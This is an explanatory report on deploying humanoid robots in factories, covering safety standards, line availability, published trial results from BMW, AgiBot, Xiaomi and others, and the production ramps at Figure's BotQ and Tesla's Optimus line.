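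The integrator starts with a risk assessment. This lists every way the installation could hurt somebody, including during cleaning and clearing jams, and rates each by how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The integrator removes hazards by design where possible, then adds guards, and relies on warnings only for what remains. A learned policy complicates this because nobody can list all the movements it might produce. A common solution is a separate safety controller that limits speed, force and working area whatever the policy commands.

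The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. Without a fence, scanners can track people and slow or stop the robot before they reach it. The minimum distance is approximately

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C*

where *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ the reaction time of the system, *T*ₛ the stopping time, *B* the distance the robot travels while braking and *C* an allowance for measurement error and outstretched arms. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and a robot moving at 1 metre a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, 0.15 metres of braking and an allowance of 0.2 metres, *S* is 1.09 metres. On a crowded line, people come that close all the time, and the robot would keep stopping.

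The alternative is to allow contact but limit its force. TS 15066 set the limit for the chest at 140 newtons for steady pressure and twice that for a brief impact. Setting the energy of the collision equal to the energy that compresses the chest gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

Here *k* is the stiffness of the chest (25,000 newtons per metre), *m*ₕ is the body mass involved (40 kilograms) and *m*ᵣ is the moving mass of the robot. If *m*ᵣ is 20 kilograms, *v* is about half a metre per second. A robot that meets this limit may therefore be too slow for the takt time.

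### Why legged robots need their own standard

These rules assume that a robot becomes safe when it stops. When a conventional arm loses power, its brakes clamp the joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls over if an emergency stop cuts the power. A rigid pole of height *L* = 1.7 metres that topples from upright hits the floor with its tip moving at √(3*gL*), about 7 metres a second. A robot would fold at the joints and fall differently, but it could weigh as much as a person and might be holding a heavy crate.

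Existing standards did not cover this hazard. According to a proposal from BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. According to ISO, the draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It includes robots that balance on wheels as well as legs, so it would probably apply to AEON, which Stuff describes as self-balancing. A humanoid that stays upright on a wide wheeled base with its motors off would not be covered, and ISO has a separate working draft for such machines.

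The standard is not finished. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national bodies comment on the text. A wider ballot and final approval normally follow before publication. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. A separate Part 2, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is to follow. Koetsier (2026) wrote in October, in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, that the rules for humanoids without fences were nowhere near ready, although makers expected to remove the fences within 18 months.

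Agility Robotics, an American maker of legged humanoids, is already trying to build robots that can work alongside people without barriers. Its earlier Digit robots had to work behind them. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The new Digit 5 detects people and can stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot cannot fall far, but kneeling takes time and working motors, so it does not help if the motors or their power supply have failed.

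### Why one weak station matters

If each station passes its work directly to the next, a stop at one soon stops them all. Suppose a line has *n* stations that fail independently, and each is available a share *a* of the time. The line is then available for a share

*A* = *a*ⁿ

With 20 stations, each available 99% of the time, *A* is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The formula slightly overestimates the loss because it includes breakdowns that occur while the line is stopped. If stations can fail only while working, the result is 83%. For the line to reach 95%, each station would have to be available 99.74% of the time, which allows about 70 seconds of downtime per station in a 7.5-hour shift.

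AgiBot said downtime losses at Longcheer were below 4%. If a line has 20 stations that each run 99% of the time, and a stop at any station halts the line, the whole line runs 82% of the time. Replacing one station with a robot that runs 96% of the time would lower that to 79%, which a plant might accept. If all 20 stations ran 96% of the time, the line would run only 44% of the time. A plant can therefore try one new robot at modest risk, but filling a line with them requires much more reliable robots or some way to keep their stops from halting the line.

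A buffer, a small stock of parts between two stations, gives that protection. When a station stops, the next station works from the stock between them, while the previous station keeps working and fills the free space in front of the stopped one. At a takt time of 60 seconds, five parts cover a five-minute stop. The station must then work faster than the line to refill the buffer. With a cycle time of 50 seconds, refilling takes 25 minutes, and another stop before then may halt the line. A very large buffer in the middle of the 20-station line would raise its availability from 82% to nearly 90%, because the two halves would run almost independently.

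Buffers also cover planned pauses. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a battery and charges in nine minutes, so a single robot is available at most 91% of the time. At a 60-second takt, a buffer of nine parts would cover the charging if the robot could catch up afterwards. But buffers take up floor space and tie up money, and a robot making bad parts can fill a buffer with them before the next station detects the problem.

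People can take over during longer stops. If a robot runs for 300 minutes between failures and each repair takes 30, the robot is available 91% of the time. If a worker starts doing the job by hand two minutes after each failure, the station loses only two minutes in every 330 and is available 99.4% of the time. This works only if somebody is free, knows the job and can reach the station safely while the robot is off, so it isn't possible in a sealed robot cell with no room for a person.

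### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla automated many difficult steps at once when it started building the Model 3 in July 2017. It planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year but built only about 2,400 in the whole fourth quarter. At its battery factory in Nevada, the automated module line did not work properly, and workers assembled modules by hand while engineers redesigned it. At the car plant in Fremont, California, a complex network of conveyors was supposed to deliver parts to the assembly line. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2018 that the network had not worked and the company had removed it.

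Tesla also removed a robot that laid fibreglass mats on battery packs. The robot often misplaced the soft mats or failed to pick them up, which kept stopping the line. Tesla then compared cars with and without the mat, found no difference in cabin noise and dropped the mat. Musk wrote that month that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". In June 2018 the company added an assembly line with much more manual work in a large tent beside the factory, and reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of the month.

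Tesla kept robots for welding and installed a new automated battery line in Nevada. Most of the automation it removed handled soft parts or moved many different parts around, and stopped everything else when it failed. Those machines were programmed, and a learned policy might well handle a mat better today. It would still have to do so on nearly every cycle, and engineers would still need to ask whether the car needed the mat.

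### How much of the factory has to change

Auto Express' *BMW employs humanoid robots to build EVs and hybrids* quotes Michael Nikolaides, a senior BMW production executive, as saying that a humanoid can go almost anywhere a person works now, "because it has the same size and the same capabilities". His point about size has some support, since Longcheer kept its conveyor and testers, and BMW put Figure's robot into an existing body shop. A conventional robot might have needed new feeders and a purpose-built cell for the same work.

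UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech* (2026). MERICS describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests.

A humanoid's shape can reduce the mechanical rebuilding a line needs, but much of the remaining work is in software, networks and safety. BMW calls a unified IT and data model across its production system a prerequisite for using AI there, and it had built one before the humanoids arrived. Longcheer's engineers spent months on communication faults that a person at the same station would not have caused. Earlier Digit robots needed barriers, which take up floor space as the fence around an ordinary robot arm does.

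Common interfaces could shorten some of that work. If robots and test machines used the same signals, engineers would not have to work out again how to connect them for each installation. In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, which listed interfaces among the areas that urgently need standards.

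## How fast and how reliably robots work on real lines

Once a robot is working on a line, plant managers need to know how much it gets done and how often somebody has to help it. Five measures cover most of this. The right-hand column applies them to a robot that takes 84 seconds per cycle and succeeds 99% of the time.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Time the station takes to complete its task once | 84 seconds |
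| Success per cycle | Share of cycles that end correctly | 99% |
| Interventions per shift | Times a person must pause, reset or help the robot | About four in ten hours, or fewer if the robot fixes some mistakes itself |
| Time between failures | Average running time from one failure to the next | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Pace relative to a person | A worker's cycle time divided by the robot's | 71%, if a worker takes 60 seconds |

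### What a success rate means over a shift

A ten-hour shift lasts 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 428 cycles of 84 seconds. At 99% success, about four of them fail. The average time between failures is

*T* = *c* / (1 − *p*)

where *c* is the cycle time and *p* the success rate, so here *T* is 84 / 0.01 = 8,400 seconds. The chance of getting through a whole shift without a failure is 0.99⁴²⁸, or about 1.4%.

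If the plant can accept one failure a week, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.95%, because five shifts contain about 2,140 cycles. A robot with a 99% success rate would fail about 20 times as often.

At the same success rate, a robot with a shorter cycle fails more often. A robot with a 20-second cycle and a 99% success rate fails every 33 minutes on average, so managers need both the cycle time and the success rate to work out how much help it will need. They also need to know what counts as a failure, because a robot that drops a part, picks it up and finishes late loses time but doesn't need anyone to intervene.

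How fast a robot needs to work also depends on the station. A robot that works at half a person's speed can do a person's daily work in two shifts if it is filling trays for later use. It can't use a second shift to catch up on a moving line, where it has to finish each task within the takt time.

### Figure 02 at BMW's Spartanburg plant

The legged humanoid Figure 02 had one job at Spartanburg. It took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them in a welding fixture, and ordinary six-axis robots then welded them together. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets:

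- a total cycle time of 84 seconds, of which loading could take 37
- correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of the cycles in a shift
- no interventions during a shift.

The robot had two seconds to place the parts to within 5 millimetres. One misplaced part spoils the whole cycle, so to meet the accuracy target the robot must place each part correctly about 99.67% of the time, if errors are independent. Even then, it could fail in four cycles a shift, so it could meet the third target only by correcting its own mistakes.

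Figure reports that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars. It does not report the cycle time, placement accuracy or number of interventions the robots achieved. The heise article *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also gives the figures for these measures as goals.

The totals allow a rough estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours of running time, that averages 150 seconds per cycle, compared with the required 84. At 84 seconds per cycle, the robots could have completed about 53,600 cycles in the same time.

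On average, the robots' output was a little over half of what continuous work at the required 84-second pace would have produced. This does not prove that the robot was too slow, because it may have kept that pace whenever it had work and spent the rest of the time waiting for parts or for the welding robots. The 1,250 hours may also include early tests, or a second robot standing by.

The totals don't measure reliability, because the robots could have loaded 90,000 parts with one intervention a week or with twenty a day. They are better evidence of endurance. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of working days. Figure estimates that the robots walked more than 200 miles in that time, which is about 11 metres per cycle. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned it for the next model.

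Figure's earlier statements about Spartanburg described a much larger operation than BMW's did. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. Fortune reported that April that, according to a BMW spokesperson, only one robot worked at any given time. It had only practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours until some point in March, when it began doing the same job during production. A video that Adcock posted around the end of March showed a second robot standing idle beside it. BMW would not comment on the discrepancy, and Figure did not answer Fortune's questions.

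Taken literally, the February statement meant that the robots were already doing production work, but they were still practising. Months of production did follow.

At BMW's Spartanburg plant, the next job for a humanoid robot is sequencing, in which Figure 03 sorts loose parts onto a trolley. BMW announced the job in late June 2026, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026). The new robot has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, which should help when other parts hide the one it needs. Mistakes may be harder to catch in this job, because a part in the wrong slot could go unnoticed until the trolley reaches the assembly line. BMW gave no target for speed or accuracy in its announcement.

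### Tablet testing at Longcheer

AgiBot has published much fuller results for its wheeled G2 robots at Longcheer's tablet factory. During the livestream in June 2026, eight robots loaded and unloaded machines that ran four kinds of test, including tests for sound and stray radio emissions. AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours over six days, an output of 17,625 tablets, and a success rate of 99.99%.

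It is unclear which count the 99.99% success rate is based on. 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) reports 17,625 operations. If the rate applies to those, one or two failed, and if it applies to the 64,828 tasks, four to nine failed.

The robots failed at least once, when a communication fault left two tablets stacked on the first day. This lowered the success rate to about 99.96%, according to Shanghai Observer's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026). A single failure would produce that rate after about 2,500 tasks. On the least favourable reading, the eight robots together failed nine times in six days. That is far better than the 99% target at Spartanburg, though the job is easier because identical tablets arrive on a conveyor.

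The Shanghai Municipal Government reports a 100% success rate for separating good tablets from defective ones. But the test equipment identifies the defective tablets, and the robot only has to put each tablet in the right place.

AgiBot's figures for speed are less convincing. The company says each cycle takes 18 to 20 seconds and that its robots are 80% to 90% as efficient as human workers, according to Leitech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet. If all eight robots worked for the full 64 hours, they averaged 28 seconds per task. In the eight-hour demonstration in April, two robots averaged 25 seconds per task. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for tablets or for a test to finish.

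Output was closer to AgiBot's stated figure of 310 tablets an hour, averaging 275 during the livestream. Li Long of Longcheer, the customer, told Zhang that robots must match human workers' pace while staying very reliable, and called this "the key problem we still need to solve".

### Crates at Siemens and baskets at Schaeffler

Humanoid's wheeled HMND 01, which met its acceptance targets at the Siemens factory in Erlangen, had the simpler job of carrying crates of two sizes from a stack to a conveyor, where human operators would collect them. Siemens also reports more than eight hours of uptime.

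The robot worked for 30 minutes without help, which is about 30 moves at 60 moves an hour. If each move had only the 90% chance of success that the target required, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%. So either the true rate was well above 90%, or the robot recovered from some failures by itself, or the 30 minutes came from a favourable part of the trial, and the published figures don't show which.

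Agility Robotics' legged robot Digit is in regular use at a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the work. Digit carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets of new parts from a stamping press to a conveyor, behind a plexiglass barrier. Each trip takes about a minute, and the robot works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge.

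That allows at most 480 baskets a day, or about 240 if the walk back takes as long. The companies have not disclosed how many robots work there, and the article gives no success or intervention rate. The stronger evidence is that Schaeffler gave the robot a job that a worker used to do and promoted that worker to a supervisory position. Schaeffler also plans to use hundreds of humanoids in its American and European plants by 2030, which is a sign of confidence but is little evidence of how Digit performs now.

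### Two Chinese trials in the car industry

Xiaomi tests its own humanoid robots in its Beijing car plant. In March 2026 they spent three hours loading self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread, and succeeded 90.2% of the time. *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026) gives the cycle time as 76 seconds. At that pace, the robots would have completed about 142 cycles in three hours and failed in about 14 of them.

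By July the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). That is fast progress for four months, but the robots still failed twice as often as people. In an eight-hour shift of 379 cycles, they would fail about eight times and a worker about four.

In November Xiaomi announced its robots' first full eight-hour shift, which was at a different station. There they take flexible side covers for centre consoles out of bins and place them in racks. Their success rate at this task was only 90% in July, so the 98% from the nut station is weak evidence of how reliably they worked during that shift.

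Two humanoids worked with mobile robots to sort covers during an eight-hour shift at Xiaomi's EV factory. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robots met the full day's production requirement. But Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (2026), citing Electrek, notes that Xiaomi did not publish how many covers they sorted or their success rate. A blog post that Maxam cites says the humanoids charged twice during the shift.

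In a trial at Zhaofeng, a maker of car parts in Hangzhou, 15 Kuavo humanoids from the Chinese company Leju feed small metal parts to machines at 15 stations. A reporter from the business news outlet Yicai who visited in October watched a robot bend, grasp a part, carry it to the line and put it down in a little over 30 seconds. The resulting article, 第一财经's *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工* (2026), reports a 98% success rate, about 1,000 hours of running and more than 60,000 parts.

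AutoPro's *Cái kết bất ngờ khi thử nghiệm 15 robot hình người* (2026) reports that a robot takes just under 40 seconds per cycle and a worker about 15. The robots work at roughly 40% of a person's pace, so all fifteen would do the work of about six people.

At 98% success and 35 seconds per cycle, each robot fails about once every half hour, and the fifteen together fail about 31 times an hour. If a person needed one minute to deal with each failure, this would take up about half of one worker's time. That might be acceptable for robots that do the work of six people, so speed looks like the larger problem at this factory. Failures would matter more on a line where each one stopped the stations downstream.

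Zhaofeng's chairman, Kong Aixiang, had expected to unpack the robots, charge them and put them to work. At first they fell over and could not hold the parts. Grasping alone took about 15,000 training attempts. Kong now hopes to cut the cycle to 15 seconds within a year, or even six months. Ke Zhendong, a Leju executive, told Yicai that it is very easy to get a skill's success rate above 95% in a controlled setting. Raising it in the factory takes much more work because people walk past and the light changes.

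### Comparing the trials

The fifth column divides the total running time by the number of cycles, where the published totals allow it.

| Robot and site | Job | Robots and duration | Stated cycle time | Average from totals | Success rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading metal parts for welding | One at a time in early 2025; over 1,250 hours | 84 s (target) | 150 s | Unpublished; target above 99% | Figure |
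| AgiBot G2, Longcheer | Loading tablet testers | 8 robots; 64 hours in six days | 18–20 s | 28 s | 99.99% | AgiBot, during a public livestream |
| HMND 01, Siemens Erlangen | Moving crates | 1 robot; two weeks | 60 s | – | Above 90% | Humanoid and Siemens |
| Digit, Schaeffler | Carrying baskets of parts | Undisclosed number; regular work | About 60 s per trip | – | Unpublished | Agility and Schaeffler |
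| Xiaomi humanoid, nut station | Loading nuts | Undisclosed number; three hours in March | 76 s | – | 90.2% in March, 98% in July | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi humanoid, console covers | Sorting flexible covers | 2 robots; eight hours | Unpublished | – | 90% in July; unpublished for the full shift | Xiaomi |
| Leju Kuavo, Zhaofeng | Feeding parts to machines | 15 robots; about 1,000 hours | 30–40 s | 60 s | 98% | Leju and Zhaofeng |

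In all three cases with usable totals, the average cycle is roughly one and a half to two times as long as the stated one. The Zhaofeng average assumes that the 1,000 hours are the total for all fifteen robots and that each part took one cycle. Waiting probably explains much of the difference, and ordinary machines also lose time waiting. But a buyer who plans around the stated cycle time would order too few robots.

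No outside tester measured any of these results. Xiaomi was both developer and customer, and Zhaofeng isn't a neutral customer because it has a joint venture with Leju. The Longcheer trial was the most open, because the public could watch it and reporters visited the line, but AgiBot still did the counting.

The success rates can't be used to rank the robots. A tablet on a conveyor is easier to pick up than a flexible cover in a bin, and the companies may define success differently. To compare two robots fairly, a buyer would have to give them the same parts on the same line and count every time a person had to help.

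### Why most of the jobs are loading and moving

Every job in the table involves picking something up and putting it somewhere else, and other recent deployments are similar. Robots from the Chinese company Galbot handle and pick materials at the battery maker CATL, and AgiBot robots moved boxes between assembly stations in an earlier trial in 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). In November 2026 AgiBot agreed to put dozens of G2 robots on smartphone lines at Lens Technology. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports that they too will load and unload test stations.

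Factories automated the most predictable work long ago. According to Leitech, conventional robot arms handle 90% of the standardised processes in car plants. People often still work between the automated machines, moving parts from a bin to where the next machine can use them.

Purpose-built feeders can do this, but they may need changes for each new product. In Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), Cang Yu, a Galbot vice-president, gives the example of battery packs that have the same specification but carry labels in different places for different carmakers. Modifying the line can take so long that the next model arrives before the equipment has paid for itself. A robot that finds the part with its cameras may need only some new training.

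Loading also leaves the precise work to other machines. The 5-millimetre tolerance at Spartanburg was a hundred times looser than the 0.05 millimetres that car assembly often needs. At Longcheer, the tester does the inspection. Loading mistakes are fairly easy to detect and undo, because the part is visibly missing or crooked and somebody can pick it up again.

One skill can also work for many products. Leju's robots handle more than ten kinds of part, with inner diameters from 80 to 120 millimetres, and can grasp them all in much the same way.

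### What assembly by hand still demands

Wan Xin of UQI, which supplies logistics robots to car plants, told Gasgoo that the car industry's labour shortage is concentrated in assembly, picking and inspection. Humanoids have made less progress with assembly. Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task.

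Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) contrasts this with the robots' athletic results. In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But a robot that runs fast can still be clumsy at assembly, which depends on controlling the forces between two objects.

Take the job of pushing a plug into a socket. If the plug is slightly off centre, its edge presses against the socket with a sideways force of about

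*F* = *ke*

where *k* is the stiffness of the arm and *e* is the position error. With a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre and an error of half a millimetre, the force is 25 newtons, which may jam the plug or bend a pin. A person relaxes the wrist and lets the plug slide into place. If that lowers the stiffness to 1 newton per millimetre, the same error produces only half a newton.

Accurate positioning helps, but it is not enough if the arm is stiff and the socket is slightly out of place. AgiBot's robot on a battery line at SAIC-GM, a Chinese carmaker, can position itself to within 0.1 millimetres, but a loosely hanging connector could easily be further out of place than that. Conventional robots can insert rigid parts using a springy wrist or a force sensor, usually with a fixture to hold the socket still.

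Grip force is another difficulty. To lift an object of mass *m* between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

*N* = *mg* / (2*μ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the friction between finger and object. A 200-gram part needs about 2 newtons if *μ* is 0.5. If a film of oil reduces *μ* to 0.1, it needs nearly 10. Cameras don't measure friction directly, and a clear film of oil may be hard to see.

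A robot can squeeze steel rings hard every time because they will not deform, but it can't do that with soft materials. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots in garment factories that must separate two pieces of slippery fabric. Too much force distorts the cloth, and too little fails to hold it. The acceptable range of force may be narrow and can change from one fabric to the next.

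Touch sensors can help the robot stay within that range. A new AgiBot hand has sensors across the palm and small cameras inside the fingertips that detect how the surface deforms. According to AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026), the hand can detect changes in contact, force and the object's position. The policy still has to learn how to use these signals, and recordings from robots without touch sensors don't contain them. AgiBot said in June that its robots would begin some precision assembly in factories in the third quarter of 2026.

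Wiring a car is harder still. IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) names wire harnesses and cockpit assembly as the two jobs that humanoids are unlikely to master soon. A harness is a branching bundle of cables. The cables bend as the robot moves them and pull on each plug. The robot has to route the harness through the car body, often in places its cameras can't see well, and feel each connector click into place.

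Each added step also lowers the overall success rate. If a harness has 20 connectors and the robot seats each one correctly 98% of the time, it completes the harness without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To reach 98% for the harness, it would need about 99.9% for each connector. Some mistakes would also be hard to notice, because a plug that is not fully seated can look right and even carry current until vibration loosens it.

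## Building robots in volume and the parts that run short

Figure 02, the robot that loaded metal parts at BMW's Spartanburg plant, was a prototype. Many of its parts were cut from solid blocks by computer-controlled machine tools (CNC machining), and some took more than a week of machine time. This method suits a handful of robots, because engineers can change a part by editing a file, but it is too slow for thousands. At a week per part, making one such part for each of 12,000 robots would keep about 230 machines busy for a year.

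### From prototype to product

*BotQ*, Figure's March 2025 announcement of its factory of the same name, describes how the company redesigned its robot for volume production. The next model, Figure 03, relies on moulds, dies and stamping presses. With a steel mould, a part that used to take over a week can take under 20 seconds, so one moulding machine could make 12,000 of them in about 67 hours.

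The factory has to pay for the mould before it has a single part. If the mould costs *F*, a machined part costs *a* and a moulded part costs *b*, the mould pays for itself after

*n* = *F* / (*a* − *b*)

parts. With a $100,000 mould, a $500 machined part and a $10 moulded one, *n* is about 204. A bigger drawback is that the mould fixes the part's shape. If engineers later find that a bracket cracks, a toolmaker has to alter the mould or make a new one, which often takes weeks. It therefore pays to settle the design before buying tooling, but many faults come to light only when a company builds and runs robots in numbers.

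Figure also timed every step in building Figure 02 and found that the number of parts was one of the main causes of long assembly times. Every joint takes time to make, so the engineers merged parts where they could. Figure says they also removed nonessential components.

Carmakers can buy finished modules, such as seats or brakes, from specialised suppliers, but hardly any such suppliers exist for humanoids. Figure designed its own actuators (units that combine a motor, gears and sensors to drive a joint), batteries and electronics, and it assembles the most important modules itself. It still buys individual parts, and has had to qualify hundreds of suppliers. A supplier generally qualifies by sending samples that meet the drawing, then showing that its process consistently produces parts like them.

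Measuring a sample takes minutes, but finding out how long it lasts can take months. A gearbox meant to run for 10,000 hours would need nearly 14 months of continuous testing. Engineers shorten this by overloading it. For ball bearings, which often limit a gearbox's life, a standard approximation is

life ∝ 1 / load³

so doubling the load cuts the test from 10,000 hours to 1,250, or about seven weeks. The shortcut works only if the heavier load causes the same kind of wear as normal use.

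Factories also test robots on the assembly line, because a fault costs less to fix before other parts cover it. According to Figure, BotQ has more than 50 inspection points during assembly and runs more than 80 functional tests on each finished robot. Software records the test data for every component, so the company can trace, for example, which robots contain gears from a bad batch.

Each robot then goes through burn-in, a period of hard running before it leaves the factory. Figure's robots squat, do shoulder presses and jog for thousands of cycles. This is meant to break weak parts, such as poor solder joints, that passed the earlier tests. Suppose 5% of robots have one such part, which fails after ten hours of running on average. If failures occur at a constant rate, 24 hours of burn-in would expose about 91% of the weak parts and leave about 0.5% of the robots with a hidden weakness.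 Each extra hour finds fewer faults and uses up more of the robot's working life.

Manufacturers use burn-in to find badly made robots and endurance tests to find weaknesses in the design. In October 2026 a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles (560 kilometres) in 1.2 million steps. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that the aim was to push the machine until it failed, and that a cable supplied its power. But a treadmill mainly tests the legs, and at Spartanburg the forearm failed most often.

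### Why production ramps are slow

A production ramp is the period in which a new line climbs from its first units to its planned rate. Much of that time goes into removing faults that each seem negligible. The chances that each part is good multiply together, as they do for stations on a line. If a robot has 10,000 parts and each is 99.99% likely to be good, the share of faultless robots is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and robots have one bad part on average. To make 80% of the robots faultless, the factory could accept only about one bad part in 45,000.

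A factory can raise the share of faultless robots by improving the parts, catching bad ones before assembly, or using fewer parts. If inspection catches nine out of ten bad parts, the average robot has 0.1 faults instead of one, and about 90% of robots have none. A robot with 1,000 parts would also reach about 90% if 99.99% of parts were good, as in the original case.

Rare faults take a long time to find when output is low, so early progress is slow and speeds up as output rises. If a fault affects one robot in 100, a line that builds one robot a day will produce an example every 100 days on average, and engineers may need several examples to find the cause. At 24 robots a day, the same fault appears about every four days.

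Late deliveries are another difficulty, because a robot missing one part can't leave the line. A factory with 300 suppliers that each deliver on time in 99% of weeks would receive everything on time in only 5% of weeks. Stocks of parts cover most of these delays, but they tie up money, and a design change can make them worthless.

### What one robot an hour means at BotQ

Figure reported in April 2026 that its BotQ factory had gone from building one Figure 03 robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered more than 350 (eWeek, *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*, 30 April 2026). The first-pass yield, the share of robots that passed the final tests without rework, was over 80% and improving weekly. The battery line's was 99.3%.

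A yield of 80% is respectable for a new product with so many joints. Figure's plans allow for 3 million actuators in 100,000 robots, or 30 per robot. If 99.3% of the actuators reaching final assembly were good, only 81% of the robots would have no faulty actuator, before counting any other fault. Still, a plant that builds one robot an hour at 80% yield has to rework one every five hours. If each takes ten hours to diagnose and repair, the plant spends an average of two hours on rework for every robot it builds.

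A line that finishes one robot an hour would make 8,760 a year if it never stopped, about 4,000 with two eight-hour shifts on 250 days, and 2,000 with one shift. Figure calls the change from one robot a day to one an hour a 24-fold improvement, which assumes the line runs day and night. If the line ran eight hours a day both before and after the change, the improvement was eightfold. To reach BotQ's stated capacity of 12,000 robots a year, even a line that never stopped would have to finish one every 44 minutes.

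Shipment estimates from the time are lower than the hourly rate might suggest. In *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, Koetsier put shipments at about 60 robots in February 2026, 120 in March and possibly 240 in April. The April figure equals one robot every three hours around the clock, or slightly more than one an hour in a single daily shift.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, later told a company meeting that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*. His remarks were published in early November. If that robot was built recently, BotQ made at most 650 in just over six months, or about 1,240 a year. That is one every seven hours and roughly a tenth of the stated capacity.

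Figure may have chosen to build fewer robots than it could. It sends many of them to its own research and data-collection teams, so paying customers don't determine how fast it builds them, and it has already finished designing the next model, Figure 04. The hourly rate is good evidence that the stations can work at that speed, but the total of 1,000 is better evidence of how many robots the company produces. Its goal of 100,000 robots over four years, set in October 2025, would require an average of 25,000 a year.

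### Tesla's and UBTech's plants

Tesla has designed a far larger line. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it had started producing Optimus, its legged humanoid, at its Fremont plant, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of a line designed for a million robots a year is in place. Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate, which is about 20,000 a week.

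That means finishing a robot every 30 seconds, day and night. Tesla's biggest car plant, in Shanghai, can build more than 950,000 cars a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). Tesla is also preparing a second Optimus line in Texas, designed to eventually build 10 million robots a year.

Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it has made. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the company left the capacity entry for Optimus blank in its quarterly report and gave no figure for orders. Musk said the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest part will determine how many can be built.

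Parts of the design are also still changing. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest areas, along with custom gears whose reliability is still in doubt. Musk said the company had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. A month of continuous work is demanding for a small gear, because a finger that closes once every ten seconds closes about 260,000 times in that period.

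Tesla was more confident in its quarterly report, stating that its current manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, although it would keep changing the hardware and the process (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). Even a line that assembles robots well may need new tooling when the hand changes. The Model 3 ramp ran six months late, although Tesla already knew how to build cars. Musk's "at least a year" is therefore best taken as the earliest date, and he doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies before about the end of 2027.

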